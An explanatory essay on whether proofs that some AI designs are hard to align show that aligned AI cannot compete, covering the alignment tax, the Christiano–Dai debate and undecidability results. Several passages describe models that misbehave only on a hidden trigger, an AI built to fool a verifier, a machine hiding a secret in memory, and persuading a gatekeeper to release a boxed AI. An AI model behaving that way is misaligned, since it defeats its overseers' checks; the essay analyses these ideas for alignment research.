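# Does showing that aligned AI is hard to build show that it cannot compete with unaligned AI?

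## What "aligned" and "competitive" mean

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims of the people they work for. It matters most for systems capable enough to do serious damage if they pursued other aims. Companies and governments compete to build such systems, so a safe method does little good if everyone can get more from an unsafe one, sooner and for less money.

Writers on the subject often make two different claims together. The weaker claim is that a particular AI design is hard or impossible to align. The stronger claim is that no aligned AI of any design that people could build would keep up with the unaligned AI they could build instead. Suppose someone proves that a certain kind of reinforcement-learning agent (a system that learns from rewards) always ends up with goals of its own. That would settle the weaker claim for that agent, but it would not show whether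 a different, aligned system could do the same work at about the same price. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the cryptographer Wei Dai disputed how much a result of this sort supports the stronger claim.

People easily confuse the two claims because difficult work takes money and time, so a design that is hard to align sounds like one that will lose. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, reports that people often view safety and capability as substitutes, and describes the "alignment tax" as a burden that slows development. Some formal models assume from the start that alignment is a disadvantage. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models populations of AIs that copy themselves, this disadvantage makes an aligned AI reproduce more slowly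 than a self-directed one in normal times, unless rewards from humans make up the difference. That is reasonable to study, but the model is not evidence that the disadvantage exists, because it assumes it.

### Aligned and unaligned

An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operators want and does not significantly pursue other goals. Older posts often call such an AI "benign". An AI is unaligned if it significantly pursues goals that its operators do not share.

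In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano used "alignment" to mean that the AI is trying to do what you want it to do. An assistant that misreads a request and books the wrong flight can be perfectly aligned but bad at its job. Whether an AI is good at what it tries to do is a separate question, so it makes sense to ask whether an aligned AI can compete.

Other people use "aligned" differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several ideals, including avoiding an AI takeover and "social judiciousness", and argues that these two can conflict. Making a system more competent may prevent harms caused by incompetence, but someone worried about takeover may object to the added competence. If "aligned" included having good judgement, every aligned AI would be fairly capable by definition, which would partly settle whether aligned AI can compete.

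### Competitive with what?

An AI is competitive if it is nearly as capable and cheap as any other AI, aligned or not, that people could build at the time, and is available nearly as early. Christiano's essay *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* gives a demanding version of the same idea. Ideally, an aligned AI would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that people could build by any means. It would not need much more data or computation, or extra engineering for each new field, and developers would not have to give up particular techniques to align it.

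The words "any other AI" are important because they cover everything people could build, not only the aligned system's unaligned twin, meaning the same design without the alignment work. Suppose there are three designs, and one number measures how useful each is. Design A scores 100, but nobody can align it. Design B scores 60 whether or not anyone aligns it. Aligning B loses no usefulness, but B is still far from competitive. Design C scores 97 after alignment, so it is competitive even though nobody can align the most useful design. A small gap between a system and its twin is necessary for competitiveness, since people could build the twin, but it is not sufficient, since they could also build a more useful design.

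Without this wide comparison, the problem becomes trivial. Christiano points out in his essay that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with a proposal to build AI only at the level of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would still build more advanced ones because the benefits are so large. They add that even a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use it.

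### The parts of competitiveness

"Nearly as capable, cheap and early" packs several comparisons into one phrase, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, takes them apart:

- **Performance:** how well the system does the relevant tasks, compared with its competitors.
- **Cost:** how much it costs to build, to operate, or both.
- **Date:** how soon people can have it.

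Which of these matters depends on the contest the system is in. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single lab's AI improves so fast after passing some threshold that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. In that scenario, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer. In another, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades. A delay of 100 days then hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of price and quality win.

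An argument about one part therefore does not automatically apply to the others. For example, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argues that aligning an advanced AI foreseeably takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of doing things. This is a claim about date, and someone could accept all of it and still think that the finished aligned system would be as good as any other.

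Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, draws a different distinction, between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do what people want advanced AI to do. Imitative amplification, one of the proposals, could meet either condition without the other. Developers train a model to imitate a human who answers questions with the model's help, then repeat the process with the improved model. This is training competitive if imitation turns out to be an efficient way to learn. It is performance competitive if people can break any hard task down into easier ones, but not if some tasks require insights that no series of small steps can reproduce.

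In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divides the burden of aligning a model into three "taxes". A performance tax is the capability the model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, in researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model (one trained on raw data, with no alignment training) into a version aligned well enough to release.

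The three schemes line up roughly like this:

| What one compares | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished system | Performance | Performance | Performance tax |
| Cost of building it | Cost | Training | Development tax |
| Cost of running it | Cost | Performance, by implication | Performance tax, as extra computing |
| When it is ready | Date | Training (keeping a lead) | Time-to-deployment tax |

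The row on running costs is awkward because the same disadvantage can be described as lost performance or as higher cost. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it. If the aligned model must write two answers to every question and keep the better one to match the baseline, the tax is 100%. Kokotajlo would call that a cost disadvantage. The two descriptions are compatible, since extra computing can often improve quality. But a "10% tax" can mean a slightly worse product, a slightly more expensive one, or a larger development budget, so it is worth checking which is meant before comparing two figures.

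### The alignment tax

The alignment tax (or safety tax) is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The reference entry on the term at the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment eliminates all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

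These extremes also depend on which unaligned AI is used for comparison. A total tax on one design means that nobody can align that design and keep anything useful, which is only the strongest form of the weaker claim. The stronger claim needs a large tax measured from the best AI of any design. Zero tax on a design removes the reason to prefer its unaligned version, but an unaligned AI of a better design could still outcompete it.

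The alignment tax can also be negative. Leike allows for this, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the phrase "alignment subsidy" for the case where alignment makes a system perform better. People include different things in the tax depending on their purpose. *Legal Alignment* counts technical, financial and procedural burdens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts loss of general capabilities and difficulty of implementation, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that keeps both low.

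Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, finds no earlier mathematical definition of the tax and proposes one. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, an arrow *v* of length 1, and that each capability has a direction of its own. The capability directions together span a subspace *C*. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of *v* that lies inside *C*:

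τ = ‖P_C v‖², which is always between 0 and 1.

Alignment training can shift the model's representations by at most a distance *B*, so the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). This equals *B* at τ = 0, 80% of *B* at τ = 0.36, and zero at τ = 1.

Young reads a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but the formula doesn't establish this because squaring removes the sign. τ is 1 if the safety direction coincides with a capability direction, so that the two improve together, and also if it points exactly the opposite way, so that improving one worsens the other. The rate therefore measures how entangled safety and capability are, but not whether improving safety helps or hurts capability, which depends on the direction. It is also a comparison with the twin, since it concerns the effect of aligning a given model.

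### Linear and sublinear overhead

A tax measured on one system may say little about the next, much larger one. What matters then is how the extra cost grows.

Overhead is linear if it stays a fixed share of the project's cost. At 10%, alignment adds $100 million to a $1 billion project and $10 billion to a $100 billion project. Overhead is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the project, so that its share shrinks towards zero. Suppose it again starts at $100 million on a $1 billion project, but grows as the 0.6 power of project size. A $100 billion project is 100 times as large, so its overhead is about 16 times as large (100^0.6 ≈ 15.8), or $1.6 billion. The share falls from 10% to about 1.6%, and at $1 trillion it would be about 0.6%.

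Christiano's essay defines success as the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and running overhead falling towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. This standard doesn't require alignment to be free, since total spending in dollars may keep rising forever.

A sublinear overhead can still be large. Suppose the power remains 0.6, but alignment costs five times as much as the rest of a $1 billion project. At $100 billion the overhead is 79%, and it falls to 10% only when the project reaches about $18 trillion. A linear overhead of 0.1% never shrinks, but it would hardly matter. The growth rate describes the overhead in the long run, but whether an aligned system is competitive in a given year also depends on the starting level.

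Parts of the cost of alignment may stay fixed or shrink as models grow. Leike judges that most of the development cost of aligning a language model does not depend on the model's size, so aligning one ten times larger would take a similar effort. In the most favourable case, where the cost is completely fixed, $100 million would fall from 10% of a $1 billion project to 0.1% of a $100 billion one. But Leike also expects that at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, and then the cost could jump. In Young's model, some of the overlap between safety and capabilities arises only because a model must pack many features into limited space. This overlap shrinks as the space grows, provided the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the space. Overlap that comes from the structure of the data remains, however large the model.

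Both ways of stating overhead also measure resources, and more resources do not always make a project finish sooner. An aligned project could spend a vanishingly small share of its budget on alignment and still finish 100 days late because some tests have to run one after another, and in Kokotajlo's fast scenario it would then lose.

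## The premises missing between the two claims

Christiano and Dai's dispute took place in the comments on a post comparing Christiano's approach to alignment with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, wrote the post, probably in early 2017, since MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a post on why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions. Much of the thread concerns other matters, such as how an AI should handle unsolved philosophical questions. But in a few comments, Christiano and Dai worked out fairly exactly what a failure to align one kind of AI would show.

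### Solutions and obstructions

Taylor attributes to Christiano the view that almost all technical problems either have a solution that people can find or are impossible for a good reason. An obstruction is a good reason of this kind, one that rules out a whole class of attempts.

In her example from statistics, researchers train a model on one set of data and want a guarantee that it will work on another. Good guarantees are available if both sets come from the same source, with the same things turning up equally often, but not if a simple test can tell the sets apart. In that case, two models can agree on all the training data and behave completely differently on the new data, and nothing in the training data shows which one to trust. This result is stronger evidence than a list of failed attempts because it also covers attempts that nobody has made.

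On this view, researchers should alternate between proposing solutions and looking for reasons why whole classes of solutions fail. In alignment, that means starting with the most ambitious goal. Suppose an unaligned AI is competent because its developers trained it by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve a score. Researchers should try to build an aligned AI that is competent for the same reason, or find out what prevents it. Taylor thought that finding an obstruction would show researchers which part of the goal to relax. It would also help convince others that they need to coordinate, because aligned AI might otherwise lose to unaligned AI.

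Dai doubted that there was a fundamental obstruction to building an efficient aligned AI, since such AIs almost certainly exist somewhere among all possible minds. Dai thought it more likely that building one would take much more time and money than building an unaligned AI, for many "messy" reasons. Research might show that certain approaches fail, but such a result could cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

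Taylor answered that messy failures could add up to something close to an obstruction. Researchers might spend ten years making aligned versions of various algorithms and find that each version is weaker because it leaves out some source of the original's power. They would study that source, build an aligned version that includes it, and find that another source is missing. If they also had good reasons to think this pattern would never end, the result would be about as useful as a proof.

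Another commenter objected that nobody could yet say what an "aligned version" of an algorithm is, so researchers wouldn't know whether they were failing. Taylor replied that never making the idea precise would itself be a visible failure. This seems right, but after ten years without a good definition, people would still know little about whether aligned AI can compete.

### From any AI to a research programme

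Christiano explained in the thread that he wanted a way to transform an arbitrary AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work, rather than just one aligned AI. He expected a clear answer in the end: either such a transformation exists, or there is some hard-to-align design and an argument for why nobody can align it.

Dai objected to both halves. Taken literally, the transformation would have to turn any AI into an aligned AI that was just as efficient, always for the same fixed effort. Dai thought this was obviously impossible. As for the other half, even if researchers find a design and prove that nobody can align it, this doesn't show that aligned AI can't compete. The people who need convincing will think there is almost certainly another way to build a competitive aligned AI, one that doesn't start from that design.

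In reply, Christiano asked for less. He now wanted a general recipe for each research programme, meaning a line of work that might yield powerful AI. One such programme is to look for better kinds of deep learning models and better algorithms to train them, and run the results on ever larger hardware. The recipe would turn the programme's intermediate products (the hardware, the kind of model, the training algorithm) into an aligned AI about as good as what the programme would otherwise produce. He also dropped the requirement that the extra work be a fixed amount, which he considered too strong. Ideally, it would be sublinear.

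Asking for a recipe is much more modest than asking for the original transformation. The transformation starts from a finished AI, which may already have the wrong goals and may be a program that nobody can take apart. A recipe starts from the ingredients, so it can be used to train a different system.

Christiano suspected that recipes exist for some programmes and not for others. He had already identified a possible obstruction in algorithms that build a model of a human and then search for whatever the model rates most highly. For example, a system might learn to predict how good people would find a translation, and then pick the translation with the best predicted rating. Christiano said this obstruction could well be insurmountable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

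He conceded Dai's point about the people who need convincing. He wrote that, at best, someone might agree that one particular programme is dangerous. He thought this was enough, because people could then switch to a programme without the problem, or continue with the dangerous one and agree that they need other measures to avert the risk.

Christiano narrowed the conclusion to one his evidence could support, instead of defending the step from "nobody can align this" to "aligned AI can't compete". The option of moving to a better programme assumes that there may be one, and if that programme is good enough, the stronger claim is false.

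### The combination problem

Dai then pointed out that even if programmes A and B each have a recipe, someone may be able to combine their products into a more efficient unaligned AI for which there is no recipe. Conversely, A and B may have a recipe together even if neither has one alone. Dai concluded that a meaningful statement has to treat the entire world as one research programme, and asked whether Christiano agreed.

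Suppose, using invented numbers, that recipe A yields an AI that scores 70 for usefulness, or 68 after alignment, and recipe B yields one that scores 60, or 59 after alignment. Each AI loses little usefulness when aligned. But if combining the recipes yields an AI that scores 100 and that nobody can align, the best aligned AI still scores 68 and is far from competitive. Combining recipes could also make alignment possible. Suppose A produces powerful models that nobody can inspect, and B produces tools for inspecting models but nothing powerful. Neither yields a powerful aligned AI by itself, but the two together might.

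Christiano's translation example is a combination of this sort, since it joins a learned model to a search. The model may be harmless when people only use it to rate ordinary translations. But when a search is added, it goes through vastly more candidates and picks the one the model rates highest, which may be rated that high only because the model is wrong about it.

Christiano described a way of working without saying whether he agreed about the whole world. He hoped to get technique A working, then B, then both together, choosing the order by guessing which combinations people would deploy. He expected researchers who can handle A and B separately to often be able to handle them together, though some interactions will certainly create new problems. He also said the plan had little chance without new abstractions, meaning ideas general enough to apply to many programmes.

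The arithmetic supports him on this last point. Ten techniques allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow over a million. Nobody can deal with that many one by one, so general ideas would have to cover most of them.

The reply is reasonable as a research plan. To show that aligned AI can compete, researchers only need a way to align whichever combination yields the best AI. They don't know in advance which one that will be, but they can make a sensible guess, and they don't need to solve combinations that nobody uses. Showing that aligned AI cannot compete requires considering every combination, because the claim fails if even one that was overlooked can be aligned and is nearly as good as the best. For that purpose, Dai is right that the whole world's research is what counts.

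### The two claims in logical form

A remark in Taylor's post explains much of this. She thought that if Christiano's approach was doomed, it was probably because finding a single good AI is far easier than turning arbitrary unaligned AIs into competitive aligned ones. She wrote that there is "a kind of 'universal quantifier' implicit" in the harder task. In formal logic, a universal quantifier means "for all" (∀), and its counterpart means "there exists" (∃).

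Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, use the same pair of symbols to distinguish hopes behind MIRI's theoretical research. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict how the advanced AI x will act. One hope is for a theory good enough to build at least one AI with this property (∃x P(x)). A far more ambitious hope is for a theory that covers any AI anyone might build, by whatever method (∀x P(x)).

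Christiano's goal in the thread is the more ambitious one, that every research programme has a recipe. A single exception would make this false, so an obstruction to one programme can show at most that some research programme has no recipe. The claim that no aligned AI can compete is much stronger, because it covers every programme.

Both claims can be written in the same notation. Let *d* be a design and *w* a way of aligning it. Let V(*d*, *w*) be the overall value of the resulting system in a particular contest, taking performance, cost and date together. Let V* be the value of the best AI, aligned or not, that people could build at the time. Let ε be the largest shortfall that still counts as "nearly as good", such as 10%.

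The weaker claim, in its "impossible" version, concerns a single design X:

∀*w*: *w* does not align X.

The stronger claim concerns all designs:

∀*d* ∀*w*: if *w* aligns *d*, then V(*d*, *w*) < (1 − ε)V*.

Unlike the weaker claim, the stronger claim covers all designs. The weaker claim is also only about whether alignment works at all, while the stronger one is about how well the result compares with the best alternative. The stronger claim could therefore be true even if people could align every design, as long as aligning a design always made it uncompetitive.

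### What the step needs

To get from a result about X to the stronger claim, one needs four further premises:

1. Every way of aligning X fails, including the ways that nobody has tried.
2. No other design gives an aligned AI that is about as good as X. This includes combinations of known designs, and designs that nobody has invented yet.
3. The difficulty is a lasting cost, and not research that someone does once and everyone then shares.
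4. The unaligned rival escapes the difficulty.

A proof that nobody can align X is enough to establish the first premise. It also makes the third premise unnecessary for X, because there is no aligned X whose cost could fall. If the result is only that X is hard to align, the argument needs all four premises.

Three hypothetical AI designs show how much depends on the missing premises. Designs X, Y and Z score 100, 98 and 60 for usefulness. Before alignment, they cost the same and are ready on the same day. Someone then proves that nobody can align X.

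Suppose people can align Y for 5% more, with no loss of usefulness. The aligned AI then does 98% as well as unaligned X at 105% of the cost, or about 93% as much for each dollar (98 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 93.3). If anything within 10% counts as competitive, aligned AI competes and the stronger claim is false. But if people can align only Z, the best aligned AI scores 60 even if aligning it is free, and the stronger claim is true.

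The proof about X is exactly the same in both cases. The cases differ only in a fact about Y, which nobody can learn by studying X. (The tolerance matters as well. If only a shortfall of up to 5% counted as "nearly", aligned Y would also fail.)

#### Ways that nobody has tried

Most evidence that a design is hard to align consists of failed attempts to align it. In a November 2016 post, Christiano warned about claims that nobody can solve some problem, because such claims must hold for every possible approach. He compared them to claiming that nobody can ever break into a particular computer system.

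In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano said that people should not infer much from a few failed attempts to solve a problem. As a rough guide, he said that if one makes up problems about algorithms at random, many are impossible. Of those that are possible, many take a year of effort, and many of the rest take ten or a hundred years. Alignment may be harder than this comparison suggests, because it is less tidy than most problems about algorithms. Christiano agreed that messy problems are more likely to need a lot of work, but he also thought they are less likely to be strictly impossible.

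Even a real obstruction may block only one method, as in a case Christiano discussed in the interview. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains something easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. Developers can't produce that input, so they can't train the bad behaviour away. Christiano accepted that this is a formal obstruction to adversarial training, but named two possible ways around it. Developers could ask for a description of an input that would cause trouble, without producing the input itself, or they could look inside the model and notice that its behaviour depends on checking for those factors. He found it plausible that one of these would work and reported that MIRI's researchers were sure neither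 would, a disagreement that the obstruction to adversarial training doesn't settle.

A way of aligning X might also fail by only a small margin. A perfectly scalable method could turn an arbitrarily sophisticated AI into an equally sophisticated aligned one. Christiano said that learning no such method exists would be "not necessarily that damning", because people might still be able to almost do it, nearly all the time. He would want to know how large the gap was. In the example, even if someone proved that nobody can align X and keep the full 100 points, an aligned X might still score 96. It would then be competitive, and nobody would need Y.

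#### Designs that nobody has looked at

Dai's objection applies here, and this gap is probably the hardest to close. Nobody can list all the designs that people could build, and the list grows every year. A claim about AI in ten years has to cover whatever people invent by then. New unaligned designs can also raise the standard that aligned AI must meet. In the example, if someone invents an unaligned AI that scores 150, aligned Y drops from 98% of the best performance to 65%.

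The stronger claim depends on whether an obstruction covers every design that people could build at the time and that would be nearly as good as the best. Dai is right that an obstruction might cover only a tiny part of the possible designs, but that share is not quite the right measure, because nearly all possible designs are useless or out of anyone's reach. One programme, such as deep learning with ever more hardware, could be a minute part of everything possible and still contain all the designs that score above 90. An obstruction to that whole programme would come close to establishing the stronger claim for as long as the programme stayed so far ahead. An obstruction that covered 99.9% of all designs but missed Y would prove nothing about competitiveness.

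Christiano's move from single designs to research programmes helps more than Dai's objection suggests, because developers can't escape a result about a whole programme by changing a few details.

Designs also share problems. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano described aligning different algorithms as potentially different games that share many subproblems. He thought that aligning expert systems, which follow rules written by people, would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. The proof about X is some evidence that Y will fail too if X fails because of a shared subproblem, but hardly any if the cause is peculiar to X. Anyone arguing from X to other designs should therefore identify which feature of X causes the failure and give reasons to think that every good design needs it.

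#### A lasting cost or a missing idea

A design can be hard to align because each aligned system needs a lot of extra work, or because nobody has yet had the right idea. Finding that idea may take a great deal of effort, even if using it then adds almost no work to each system.

Some of the most pessimistic writing on alignment is about missing ideas. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people are not on course to align an AI far smarter than humans. But he says explicitly that he is not claiming this is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice.

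He compares this with a change in neural networks. Each unit in a network uses a function to turn its input into an output. For decades most networks used sigmoids, curved functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually switched to a simpler function that works much better. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The discovery took decades, but using the new function doesn't make networks any less efficient.

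If alignment is like this, its difficulty does not put aligned AI at a permanent disadvantage, but it can cause a delay that would be decisive in a fast contest like Kokotajlo's first scenario. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. If the missing idea takes five years to find, it comes too late for that race, even if everyone can use it afterwards without any disadvantage. So to support the stronger claim, the disadvantage only has to last until the contest is over.

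Christiano was much more hopeful about finding the idea early. In the same 2019 interview, he gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve the problem on paper in advance, with no additional engineering effort. He thought MIRI's researchers would put the chance near zero. He said part of their reason was that large organisations already struggle to get things right, and a harder version of the task adds steps for everyone involved. Those steps would be a lasting burden because every project would have to take them.

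The endless process in Taylor's reply to Dai would also create a lasting disadvantage, but of a different kind. Each discovery about how to align an algorithm might be shared without extra work, but every new source of power would require a new discovery. Developers of aligned AI would then always be somewhat behind, even if they never had to repeat the same research. The gap would depend on how long each round of research took compared with the pace of the field.

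#### A rival with the same difficulty

People who argue that alignment is hard often compare aligned AI with an ideal and leave out what the unaligned rival has to do. One common argument is that programs with the right goals are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so developers are unlikely to find one. Christiano replied in the interview that programs that do one's taxes are also a tiny fraction, yet people find them. Any useful AI is similarly rare among possible programs, including an unaligned one. The argument shows a disadvantage only if aligned AIs are much rarer than unaligned AIs of the same quality, and showing that takes a more detailed argument about how developers select programs.

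Sometimes it does seem possible to build the unaligned rival without solving the hard part of alignment. In his 2016 post, Christiano imagined an automated company whose owners train it to maximise profit. Profit is easy to measure, so this training could work well. Nobody has a similar measure for what the owners want all things considered, so nobody knows how to train an AI to pursue that. If pursuing only profit is enough to outcompete other companies, such an AI can win without anyone solving this problem.

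Other cases are less clear. Dai worried that aligned AIs would have to wait for slow humans to decide difficult questions, such as how to merge with another AI or improve themselves safely, while unaligned AIs would go ahead at once. Another commenter replied that an unaligned AI doesn't necessarily have simple goals. It too may need a long time to work out what it values, and may lose something if it merges or modifies itself carelessly. Dai's argument holds if the unaligned AI has a simple, fixed goal, but it is much weaker if the AI's goals are an accidental product of training.

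The point can reverse the result in the example. Suppose people can align only Z, and whatever prevents them from aligning X and Y also makes the unaligned versions unreliable at the jobs their operators give them. X and Y score 100 and 98 on tests, but 62 in practice. Aligned Z, at 60, is then about 97% as good as its best rival, so aligned AI competes even though X is as hard to align as before.

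### The opposite error

Some people make the reverse mistake of arguing that aligned AI can compete because someone can build it. This leaves the comparison with V* out of the formula. In the example, if people can align only Z, then a design they can align exists, but aligned Z is still 40% worse than unaligned X.

Dai's point about possible minds has a similar limit, as Dai recognised. Efficient aligned AIs may well exist among possible programs, but developers can only use the ones they can find and build in time. Nobody has Yudkowsky's textbook, which would let developers do that.

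The same caution applies to the more modest hope that Rice and Manheim describe, which is a theory good enough to build at least one AI that people really understand. They explicitly allow its builders to use the theory instead of mainstream methods. That freedom makes it easier to find one understandable AI, but it removes any assurance that the AI will be as good as those that mainstream methods produce. Taylor gives a reason to expect that it won't be. Safety researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to be ahead of everyone else at making AI more capable. An aligned AI built only from their ideas would probably be quite uncompetitive. This is why Christiano wanted recipes that start from the most effective technology already available.

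## What impossibility proofs about alignment do and do not rule out

Several papers offer mathematical proofs that alignment is impossible in some sense, but they tend to conflate three different conclusions. The first is that nobody can verify alignment in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible AI, whether it is aligned. The second is that nobody can build an aligned AI. The third is that people can build one, but any they build will lose to unaligned AI.

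No procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Programmers can still write particular programs that certainly stop, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10. Whether such a program is better or worse than its rivals is a separate question.

The conclusion a proof supports depends on which systems it covers, how it defines "safe" or "aligned", and whether it compares aligned systems with unaligned ones.

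### Why no test works on every AI

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear version of the best-known argument. The paper treats an AI as a program that takes an input and returns an output, such as text or a command to a motor. It assumes that someone has already turned human values into a second program, the judge, which checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The judge accepts at least one output for every input, and rejects at least one output for at least one input. An AI is aligned if the judge would accept its output for every possible input.

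Now suppose that someone also has a verifier, a program that reads the code of any AI and always correctly answers "aligned" or "misaligned". Melo and colleagues use the verifier to build an AI that it gets wrong:

1. The new AI contains a copy of the verifier and can reproduce its own code. (This is possible. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine.)
2. When it receives the input for which the judge rejects some output, it runs the verifier on its own code.
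3. If the verifier answers "aligned", the AI returns the rejected output, which makes it misaligned.
4. If the verifier answers "misaligned", the AI returns only approved outputs, which makes it aligned.

The verifier is wrong either way, so no verifier is right about every AI. Its designer could add a special rule for this AI, but that would create a new verifier, and the same steps would produce another AI that the new verifier misjudges.

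Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A problem that no program can solve in every case is called undecidable. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Alignment, as Melo and colleagues define it, is such a property, and they describe their formal proof as essentially an application of the theorem.

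For every verifier there is some AI that it gets wrong, but that AI may differ from one verifier to the next. So it does not follow that there is an AI about which nobody can find out the truth, still less that the AI a company wants to build is such an AI. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem rules out a single machine that decides every case, but doesn't rule out settling a particular case.

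Rice's theorem also allows a verifier that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". A careful company could use only the systems that such a verifier approves. It would lose something if the verifier answered "don't know" for the best systems, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

### Building aligned systems without a general test

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system from the start, instead of taking an arbitrary AI and trying to establish afterwards whether it is aligned. They don't conclude that alignment is impossible.

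Their construction begins with a finite set of simple models proved to be aligned and a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment. Any model that developers build from these by applying the operations a finite number of times is then aligned too. Since that number has no upper limit, the construction gives infinitely many provably aligned systems without a general verifier.

An ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle one could run the network on each and submit every output to the judge. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, but the check is infeasible in practice. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, allows about 2 × 10^90 possibilities, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms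 in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the network's outputs. The judge checks each output, and the system returns it if the judge approves. Otherwise, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is sure to approve. So every output the system returns has the judge's approval, whatever the network has learned. This works for any model that always halts, even if nobody understands how the model works.

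They concede that the filter makes the system slower, because the judge has to run every time, and that replacing rejected outputs with stock answers may make it less accurate. How much this matters depends on the judge. If the judge needs 3% as much computing as the network and rejects one output in 200, most people would call the filtered system competitive. The proof that the filter works also covers a judge that needs four times as much computing as the network, but that system would need five times as much computing as the network alone and probably wouldn't be competitive.

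The proof also depends on a fairly weak notion of alignment. In one of the paper's examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a filter forces the estimate to lie between 0 and 1. This guarantees a valid probability, but the estimate may still be inaccurate. A judge for advanced AI would have to recognise harmful plans, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. A filter also controls only the network's output. The network might still pursue goals that its operators don't share, within the limits of what the judge approves, and then it wouldn't be aligned in Christiano's sense.

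*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, discusses agents that call a language model in a loop. Language models stop after a fixed number of steps because their developers force them to. But an agent that keeps calling one might never stop, and a judge that looks at single outputs gives no guarantee about the agent as a whole. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent to halt after a limited number of steps, for example by penalising it for running too long, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. They accept that this would reduce what the agent can do over long periods. A rival without the limit could keep going, so the limit may be a competitive disadvantage, although they don't estimate its size. They also point out that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but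 doesn't make the system aligned.

Even so, the construction shows that "no aligned AI exists" does not follow from "no general verifier exists". Other authors draw much broader conclusions from undecidability. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove mathematically that misalignment is inevitable, based on undecidability and the impossibility of predicting some systems without running them. Neither premise is enough by itself. A filtered network can be impossible to predict and still never return an output that the judge rejects. Their claim is also about perfect alignment, and an AI can try to do what its operators want without being perfect.

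### What Rice's theorem leaves out

Fox argues mainly against *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), by Alfonseca and colleagues. As Fox describes it, they call a machine contained if its outputs never harm humans, then use Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can decide which machines are contained.

Fox objects that Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend on which output a machine gives for each input. Whether a machine is contained may also depend on how it computes those outputs. Two machines could give the same harmless answers while one of them writes a dangerous secret in its memory before each answer and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so Fox would call only the other machine contained. Both machines compute the same function, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover containment in this sense.

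This removes one proof that containment is undecidable, but it doesn't provide a way to decide whether a machine is contained. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable. As evidence, he cites experiments from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played an AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out in three cases out of five. These experiments are a good reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they have little bearing on whether a procedure could identify contained machines.

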